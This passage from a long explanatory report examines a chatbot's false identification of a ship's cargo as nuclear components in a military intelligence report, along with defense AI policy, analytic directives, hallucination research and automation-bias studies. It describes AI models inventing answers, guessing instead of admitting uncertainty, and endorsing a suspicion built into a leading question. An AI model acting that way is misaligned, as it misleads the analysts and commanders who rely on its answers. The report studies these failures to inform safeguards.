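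The memo also calls for metrics on how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", but these are meant to keep political ideology out of the models. The memo doesn't call for counting errors or tell users to check an answer before they act on it. Such instructions might be in a classified annex, and a strategy memo wouldn't necessarily cover how to use the tools. Still, a commander who read it in January would have learned that the secretary wanted people to use AI more, and soon.

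### The argument over speed

Officials defend the hurry mainly by pointing to China. They told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary that could use AI to stay a step ahead, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. President Trump made a similar argument when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Hegseth also argued for speed, saying "Speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

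A more practical argument is that American agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. In 2019, a contractor working with the Defense Intelligence Agency used AI to look for Chinese companies involved in the illicit fentanyl trade. It found twice as many companies as analysts working without AI, and 400 percent more people in illegal or suspicious commerce, according to Bajak. Spotting illicit nuclear parts among thousands of legitimate shipments is a similar problem. However, the published figures do not include how many of the extra names turned out to be innocent, which is the number that matters in the ship case.

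In a speech in Honolulu in August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, argued that faster AI-enabled analysis lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible some years ago. He also warned that AI is damaging trust in information. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), he meant enemies who use simple AI tools to spread doubt about what is true. The ship report caused similar confusion, although no enemy was involved.

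Critics have made different complaints. In a letter of July 2, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Pentagon had expanded AI throughout the military, including in the Iran war, without releasing meaningful information about the guardrails in its contracts or how it uses the tools. Her complaint is about secrecy and leaves open whether good guardrails exist. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argued that the tools make their users' own judgment worse. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) interviewed the scholar Shen Yi, who accepted that AI can shorten intelligence analysis but saw a danger when speed takes precedence over verification.

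Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first big AI project, put the responsibility on commanders. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He was talking about targeting, and added that specialists in that field had been disappearing for two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If intelligence staffs are similarly short of people, telling them to check more will not achieve much by itself.

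The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of speed. The race with China is about how many years the military takes to adopt AI well. Having a second person spend twenty minutes checking a report about one ship does not slow that down, and a false report that nearly leads American troops to board a Chinese ship does not help the US win. The officials' argument is a good reason to buy models quickly and give them to many people, but not much of a reason to skip checking the answers. Checking every report is harder at a wartime headquarters that gets hundreds of leads a day, because spending twenty minutes on each would leave some unread. Even there, it would make sense to reserve the careful check for the few reports that could lead to an armed boarding.

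Some intelligence officials were more cautious in 2024, before the war, when another administration was in office and the models were weaker. Mulchandani recommended treating the models as a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have a brilliant idea but may also be making it up. John Beieler, then the AI chief for the director of national intelligence, told Bajak that the agencies did not want to deploy something quickly and discover its side effects years later.

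### Directives 203 and 206

The main American rules for intelligence analysis are two directives from the director of national intelligence. Both have been in their current form since 2015, and neither was written with chatbots in mind.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis. It requires analysts to be objective, to use all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards, several of which are relevant to the report on the ship's cargo. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods. They must express uncertainty properly, and the directive assigns percentages to phrases such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 percent. They must also separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations.

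Directive 206 requires analytic reports that go out to readers to cite the sources for their significant statements, much as an academic paper does with endnotes, and to describe how good those sources are. Mulchandani described the same need when he told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from".

The standards of Directive 203 very probably applied to the ship report, and the sourcing rules of Directive 206 probably did too, although the directives formally bind only the intelligence community, a legally defined group of 18 organizations. That group includes the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not US Special Operations Command or SOCPAC. However, the Pentagon has adopted Directive 203's standards for its own analysts who combine several types of intelligence, including those at the combatant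 commands. Its inspector general applied those standards when investigating complaints that CENTCOM had distorted its intelligence on the Islamic State, in a report published in 2017. Many civilian analysts at the commands are also employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which the directives bind directly.

It is unclear which format the analyst used. CNN's account, as retold, mentions only a standard intelligence report, but the military also has standard formats for passing on raw information, such as an informant's statement or a foreign newspaper article. Reports in these formats are not meant to contain analysis, and the two directives do not govern them in the same way. If the analyst used one of these formats, some of the rules below would not have applied, and readers could have taken the nuclear claim for something a source had reported.

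Assuming that the report counted as analysis, the directives offered guidance at nearly every step. When the chatbot produced its identification, the analyst should have looked for other explanations of the cargo. For most dual-use goods, the obvious one is that they are meant for a factory. In the draft, the analyst should have separated what the manifest contained from what anybody concluded from it. For a hypothetical manifest listing "electrical converters", a report that followed Directive 203 would tell readers that an intercepted document lists converters, that some converters can drive centrifuges, that most cannot, and that the analyst has low confidence in any link to a weapons program. The military would be very unlikely to launch aircraft because of such a report.

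The sourcing rule could have caught the error more mechanically, by requiring the analyst to find a document that supported the statement that the ship carried nuclear components. If the chatbot had made the connection up, the analyst would have found no such document, and the problem would have been clear before the report went out. But if the chatbot had repeated a mistaken database entry, the analyst could have cited that entry in good faith and satisfied the rule. The analyst might also have cited whatever documents the chatbot listed without opening them, which would have made the report look better sourced than it was.

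Neither directive guarantees that a second person reads a draft before release. Agencies have to evaluate samples of their reports against the standards, but they mostly do this after release. Review before release depends on each organization's procedures, and those of the analyst's command are not public.

### The AI principles and the rules on disclosure

Since February 2020, the Defense Department's principles for AI have required its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply throughout the department, so they covered a special operations command without the complications described above. Schuler noted that the Pentagon had kept them alongside the new strategy.

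Three of these principles are relevant here. "Responsible" means that people must exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for how they use AI, so the analyst could not pass the blame to the chatbot. "Traceable" means that the staff involved should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data. If the analyst could not tell which documents an answer came from, either the tool fell short of this principle or the analyst had not been taught to use it. "Reliable" means that a system should have well-defined uses and be tested for them. Someone should therefore have decided whether identifying cargo from manifests was one of this chatbot's uses, and tested it on examples with known answers. There is no public evidence either way about whether anyone did.

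The principles are too general to specify how many sources an analyst must open, or whether the analyst must tell readers that a chatbot helped. They are also policy rather than law, and Hegseth's board can waive policy requirements. In a section of his memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth also orders the chief AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. No one has reported that the board waived anything relevant to the ship.

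The closest thing to a direct rule on disclosure was in the Biden White House's October 2024 framework for AI in national security. It barred agencies from sending out intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without enough warning for readers to recognize it as such. The ship report may have violated this rule, since the officials who examined it apparently learned of the chatbot's role only at the last moment. But the analyst started from real intelligence about a manifest and could argue that the report was therefore not based "solely" on AI output. It is also unclear whether the framework still applied. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and the January 2026 memo doesn't mention the framework.

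Directive 203 arguably requires analysts to disclose chatbot use anyway, because they must describe their methods and asking a chatbot to identify a cargo seems to be a method worth describing. An analyst might reply that nobody reports using a search engine or a spell-checker. That reply is fairly persuasive for the formatting step but much weaker for identifying the cargo, which was the purpose of the report.

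Congress has started to add its own rules. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses Hegseth's demand for wartime speed alongside binding provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. One provision requires the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing AI models, but the deadline is in 2027. The framework would help an office choose a chatbot, though it would not show an analyst how to check a particular answer.

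### Whether a single standard exists

CNN reported that AI adoption across the military and the intelligence agencies is decentralized, and that no single standard governs how to verify AI output. Accounts of its report differ on what the missing standard would cover. Schuler applied it to AI-generated information in general, while The Maritime Executive limited it to catching mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. The Jerusalem Post cited multiple US officials as saying that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards.

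The finding is probably right, but common standards for analysis do exist, and they cover a statement from a chatbot as much as one from a human colleague. There seems to be no common procedure for applying them that sets out who opens the cited documents, who reads the draft, and where the report mentions AI. At least, none has surfaced for the department as a whole. Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* reported a similar gap. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described using GenAI.mil to draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, and it was unclear how anybody reviews such reports for accuracy. Individual commands may well have strict rules that they do not publish.

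Officials have defended this variety. They told Bajak in 2024 that AI missions differ too widely between agencies for one approach to suit them all. That is partly reasonable, since checking a satellite image and checking an intercepted email take different skills, but it works less well when one command relies on another's report. The intelligence on the manifest came from a headquarters in Hawaii, the analyst may have worked in Florida, and CENTCOM would ordinarily have ordered any boarding. If each of those commands had its own rules for AI, CENTCOM's staff could not tell from the finished report which checks another command's analyst had been required to make.

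## Experiments on how language models get facts wrong

The chatbot could have mistaken a harmless item on a manifest for evidence of a nuclear weapons program in at least five ways. It may have had no useful document and generated an answer from patterns in its training text. Its search program may have fetched documents about something else. The model may have combined two accurate but unrelated records, or inferred too much from a vague description of the goods. Or the analyst may have asked a leading question and the chatbot accepted its premise. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, but researchers have tested language models on tasks that resemble most of them, and the results give some idea of how easily such errors could happen.

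An invented manifest helps distinguish the five. Suppose one line lists twelve crates of "electrical converters" that a company called Blue Heron Electric is sending to a trading firm in Dubai. The converters actually run water pumps.

### Answers from memory

If someone asks a language model about Blue Heron without giving it any documents, it will often answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a prominent explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that the first stage of training creates factual errors and that later stages fail to remove them, partly because of how developers score their models.

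After the first stage, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible statement. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a job that looks easier, which is sorting a mixture of true and false statements. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model generates. V is the set of plausible true statements, including "I don't know", E is the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of mistakes in the sorting job, on a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half false ones drawn at random. The model sorts a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between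 how often the model generates statements above this threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of two arises because all the falsehoods share half of the mixture equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If one of them passes as true, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the mixture. Each mistake of this kind therefore counts at least double in the model's output. The other kind of mistake is a true statement that fails the sort. A calibrated model generates failing statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Since there are only |V| true statements and each failing one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, all but a few of the failing statements it generates must be false.

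For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. If the model missorted a hypothetical 10 percent of the mixture, at least about 19 percent, minus δ, of the birthdays it generated would be false. The argument holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues calculate that a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many more the text leaves out. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many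 times.

The same contrast probably holds for cargo. Many articles mention that centrifuges need frequency changers, but Blue Heron's product range might be on one web page or none. A model would then be reliable about the general fact but not about the company, and an answer that mixed the two could sound well informed.

The inequality is less useful for yes-or-no questions. A question such as "Is this cargo part of a nuclear weapons program?" has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, which usually makes the lower limit negative. Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for questions with few possible answers.

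### What the scoring rewards

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and truthful, which reduces false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and answering "I don't know" earns zero, so a model scores better by always guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

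They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, which seems closer to what an intelligence analyst needs, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with even odds loses four points on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment with four models that were public before the war. The researchers gave each model the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. They then tried a precaution in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point.

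| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with precaution | Wrong with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The precaution cut wrong answers for every model, but it also cut correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The models declined more often when the question included a reward for declining. However, with a penalty of three or nine points for an error, all four scored below zero without the precaution, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

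A model can do much better when the question allows it to say it doesn't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 species of microbe that do not exist, and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models made up an answer in 33.6 percent of 11,399 attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for the small model GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5 percent of the names. Invented names may be easier to reject than the name of a real company that rarely appears in the model's training data. Still, an analyst who adds "answer 'unknown' if the documents do not establish this" to a question could plausibly avoid many false answers.

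### Objections to the argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. If missing knowledge causes most of the errors, changing the scores will help less than they hope. The SimpleQA results partly answer this objection, because the models did respond to the stated reward. But the experimenters changed only the instructions, while the theory concerns how developers train and select models using scores that reward guessing.

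*Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that the argument grew out of. In that framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version distinguishes true statements from false ones, but its proofs assume that all the training text is true. Neither version is much help in understanding a chatbot that repeats an error from an old intelligence report.

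Kalai and colleagues also discuss an exception. Web pages, CVs and reference lists mention most academic papers several times, so models should seldom invent references, yet invented references are notoriously common. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Their lower limits apply to models straight after pretraining, whereas any chatbot has had further training. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

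Memory alone is a poor explanation for the error about the ship, because the chatbot reportedly had open-source material and secret intercepts to draw on, and answering from documents is a different process from answering from memory. But the chatbot could have used memory to fill a gap in the documents. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive.

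### Documents about something else

A chatbot's search program typically looks for similar wording, so a question about converters on a ship bound for the Gulf might bring up an old report about customs officers seizing frequency changers headed to an Iranian enrichment plant. The report is accurate but unrelated to Blue Heron. If the model uses it anyway, it can include the seized goods in its description of the new cargo.

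A model that reads its documents well may still make up answers that aren't in them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on documents about a simulated world, so they could not have learned the answers in training. Some questions were about things in the documents, and others were about people or objects that did not exist. With about 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3 percent on reading the documents correctly, but it made up answers to 30.4 percent of the questions about nonexistent things. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, made up answers to 96.3 percent of them. Most models made up more answers as the documents got longer.

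This result is worrying for anyone who searches intercepts and trade records together, because such a search can easily return a lot of text with nothing about the cargo's purpose. But DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and the best models of spring 2026 may have done much better.

Models also have trouble when sources disagree. Suppose a company registry lists Blue Heron as a maker of pump equipment, while an old intelligence file lists it as a supplier to a weapons program. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared how models answered when the evidence supported the right answer and when it conflicted. On one measure, GPT-5.1's score fell from 90.2 to 46.7, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 88.4 to 54.4. Across the eight scores reported for conflicting evidence, GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on three, the same on one and lower on four. The year and a half of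 development between the two models had apparently done little to improve this skill. The test was deliberately full of contradictions, so an analyst's ordinary searches would presumably go wrong less often.

Pointing out conflicts between a model's answer and its sources helps somewhat. *ConflictScore* (2026) had models answer questions from retrieved documents, looked for contradictions between the answers and the documents, and had the models answer again. GPT-4.1 mini's first answers conflicted with the documents on 250 questions, and 43 of those answers were wrong. Its second attempt corrected 16 of them but changed 8 right answers to wrong ones. The open model gpt-oss-20b did better, correcting 25 of 39 wrong answers and changing 7 of 182 right answers to wrong ones.

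In one of the failures, several authoritative-looking sources were misleading, and the model gave the answer that most sources supported. In an intelligence database, five reports that a company supplies a weapons program may all come from one informant. A person can discover this by following the citations, but a model working from five short passages may be unable to.

The published account of the ship case fits fairly well with the idea that irrelevant or conflicting documents misled the chatbot. The chatbot searched a mixture of sources, and a large collection of intercepts on Iran could easily have included a nuclear connection. This explanation would fit less well if the analyst supplied the full manifest and the chatbot used little else.

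### Two true records and a false link

The next possibility is that the chatbot confuses two companies with similar names. In this scenario, one record accurately lists Blue Heron Electric as the shipper, and another accurately describes a different company, Blue Heron Trading, which once sold parts to a nuclear laboratory. If the chatbot treats them as one company, its conclusion is wrong even though every statement in its answer has a genuine source. This mistake is easy to make with Chinese companies because different Chinese names can have the same English spelling, and one company may use several English names.

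On test data, models can be very good at judging whether two records describe the same person or organization. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested models on this task. With its best instructions, a fairly small DeepSeek model scored 98.23 percent on F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of real matches that the model finds.

Under those instructions, the model had to look for contradictions in details such as dates and identification numbers, and declare a match if it found none. That rule is sensible for detailed records, but a manifest may contain little more than a name. With so little to contradict, the model could declare a match only because it had no evidence against one. Comparing pairs of records is also much easier than searching a whole database, where one shipper's name may resemble hundreds of others and each comparison is another chance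 for a mistake.

Errors also accumulate when an answer has several parts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had three models compile reference entries with fields such as venue and volume. Gemini 3 Flash got 88.9 percent of the fields right, but only 53.6 percent of its entries were right in every field. The corresponding figures were 81.4 and 46.1 percent for GPT-5, and 80.4 and 53.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most mistakes were omissions. GPT-5 invented information most often, in 2.2 percent of the fields. A claim about a suspect cargo similarly combines a shipper, a product, a buyer and a use, and the whole claim is false if any one of them is wrong.

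Of the five possibilities, a false link may best fit the chatbot's reported method of combining public records with intercepts. It would also have been the hardest to catch by spot-checking citations, because each document would have supported its own half of the claim. To find the error, an analyst would have had to ask whether both documents were about the same company.

### A vague description of the goods

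The model may also have misinterpreted the words "electrical converters". Converter is an ordinary term in trade, but in text about Iran it often appears next to centrifuges. If the analyst's question or the retrieved documents mention Iran, the model assigns a higher probability to the nuclear meaning, even though the goods are the same.

The closest public tests involve customs codes. *ATLAS* (2025) took 200 rulings from US customs and asked models to assign the ten-digit tariff code for each product from its description. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode got all ten digits right for 25 percent of the products, compared with 13.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

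Those figures make the models look worse than they would in the ship case, because all ten digits must match and many mistakes would be between neighboring kinds of the same product. Importers also tend to request rulings on products that are hard to classify. But a ruling normally describes the product in much more detail than a manifest does. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) likewise argues that simply asking a model for the code fails. Its test used 632 products from an online marketplace, and it notes that public tests of this kind are scarce. Neither test measures whether a model can pick out goods with nuclear uses, and even a correct tariff code would have been too broad to settle that question in the ship case.

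CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, fits this explanation particularly well. This explanation also puts the least blame on the chatbot, because the right answer may not have been in the documents. Kalai and colleagues do not count such cases as errors when the missing context lies outside the prompt. The chatbot should have answered "these could be many things", roughly as a careful engineer would have.

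### A leading question

A suspicion in the analyst's question could also have biased the answer. After pretraining, developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce highly rated ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. It treats this as a source of false answers separate from the one Kalai and colleagues describe. A model trained on such ratings will sometimes support a suspicion because the question contains it.

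The wording of a question can greatly affect a language model's accuracy. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 percent and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 to 14.4 percent when testers framed the task differently. Both are older models, and the figures do not measure the effect of leading questions about cargo.

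Nothing is known about the question the analyst asked the chatbot, so a leading question can't be ruled out in the ship case. It could also have combined with any of the other errors. An analyst who already suspected a nuclear shipment might have typed "nuclear" into the query, and the search program would then have retrieved documents about nuclear material regardless of what the ship was carrying. A chatbot for analysts should be able to handle questions that reflect their suspicions.

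### Newer models

Chatbots' measured error rates vary widely by model and test. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, the AI Index found hallucination rates between 22 and 94 percent across 26 leading models. Rates on other tests are close to zero.

On some tasks, models from around spring 2026 were no better than those from two years earlier. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) had five models write code about 40,000 times each and counted references to software packages that do not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of invented packages, at 3.63 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini had the highest, at 5.02 percent. In an earlier study, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a share of 3.59 percent. Several of the five newer models were small and cheap, so the largest ones might have done better.

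Other tests found clear progress within months. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted errors in conversations about stroke care. Seven models tested in October 2025 produced 19 hallucinations, nine of them from OpenAI's o3. Nine models tested in June 2026 produced six. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced none, while GPT-5 had produced two the previous autumn. The numbers are small, and Kalai and colleagues would expect few errors about stroke care because many texts repeat the same facts about it. They would expect more errors about an obscure exporter's product range, which few texts describe. A newer model would probably have been less likely to make the ship error, but how much less likely is unknown.

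### What a second check is worth

Even an accurate chatbot would produce mostly false alarms if it looked for something very rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 cargo in 10,000 contains components for a nuclear weapons program, and that a chatbot flags 99 percent of those cargoes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among a million cargoes, 100 would contain the components, and the chatbot would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged cargoes, or about 1 percent, would contain the components.

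If the flagged cargoes went through a second test that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag 98 of the 99 genuine cases and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. About half of the cargoes that both tests flag would then be genuine. A third such test would raise this share to about 99 percent.

The starting figure matters as much as the accuracy. If the military already had good reason to suspect this ship, the right figure might be 1 in 100, and a single flag would then have an even chance of being correct. Nobody has said why the analyst was looking at this manifest, so an outsider cannot choose between the two figures. But if the only reason was that a Chinese ship was in the Middle East during a war, the lower figure is closer to correct.

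The analyst reportedly had AI rewrite the finding as an intelligence report. The program would have produced an equally tidy report whether the finding was true or false, so the report adds no evidence about the cargo. In the example, the chance stays at 1 percent however many times somebody reformats, summarizes or forwards the finding.

Asking the same model again is slightly better than a rewrite and much worse than an independent test. In the SimpleQA experiment, when an answer counted only if the model repeated it, roughly a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained, as did two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. If a third of the 9,999 false alarms were likewise flagged again, the 98 genuine cases would be mixed with about 3,300 false ones, and only 3 percent of the cargoes flagged twice would be genuine.

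A different company's model may not be an independent check either, since it has probably learned from much of the same text and may search the same database. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 on three sets of factual questions and found cases where the two agreed and were both wrong. A better second check on Blue Heron's crates would be the manufacturer's data sheet, a call to an engineer who knows converters, or an intercept from another source about what the buyer wanted them for. Any of these could also be wrong, but probably for a different reason than the chatbot.

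## Experiments on how people judge machine-produced analysis

The chatbot's answer nearly led to a boarding only because people believed it at two points. First the analyst accepted the answer, knowing that it came from a chatbot. Then intelligence staffs and commanders accepted the report. They evidently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they were trusting a colleague, a command or a familiar kind of document rather than a machine.

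### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. Accepting a chatbot's false identification of a cargo would be an error of commission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine does better.

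Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs.

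The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and participants in a ninth got no advice.

How likely people were to change their answer after hearing from the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The chance was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding of AI, and that those who know more are better aware of its limits. However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are not error rates.

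In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

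This is encouraging for the military, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that military training may not be the cause. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. These figures seem too high given the trial counts. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, and the reported 229 rejections would be nearly all of those. In many of these 229 trials, the cadet had probably answered correctly at first and had nothing to change.

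Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although according to Kahn and colleagues the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. A rule requiring analysts to distrust every chatbot could likewise lead them to miss a real shipment of centrifuge parts.

### Accepting a chatbot's answer

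Participants in the aircraft experiments could look at the picture again, but an analyst who asks a chatbot about a vague line on a manifest may have nothing comparable to check. Several newer studies use language models and are closer to that situation.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer either correctly or incorrectly. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Those with access were also more confident (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

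The most relevant question for the ship case may be whether people who get AI advice are still willing to say they don't know, which would often be the right conclusion from a vague cargo description. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer.

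In one experiment, people declined 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where they repeated these terms before every question, the payments raised the share of declined questions from 2 to 8 percent among people with AI, and from 32 to 41 percent among people without it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but found no significant sign of this in three experiments. People with AI also asked it less often when money was at stake, and got more answers right. The stakes were far smaller than a possible clash with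 China, but the results suggest that consequences make people somewhat more careful.

Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent and the other 84.9 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The effect was presumably larger in the three cases with faulty recommendations, since the scores cover all six.

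People are especially easily persuaded by a machine that has recently been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The analyst in the ship case would have been in a similar position if the chatbot had answered a week of routine questions correctly.

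The experiment closest to the analyst's job had a more favorable result. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI search tool and automatic summaries, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average, set the scoring standard. The AI group did significantly better, mainly on short factual questions, and was no more confident than the other group. On questions that required a longer argument, the AI tool made no clear difference.

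The AI search answered both of the experiment's trick questions wrongly. One asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, when none had. But the soldiers with AI outscored the others on every question except one, so they must have done better on at least one trick question, and some of them evidently did not copy the wrong answer. The experiment had only 29 participants, so it is weak evidence about analysts in general, but it does show that using such a tool under time pressure does not always lead to a false report.

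### What makes people check

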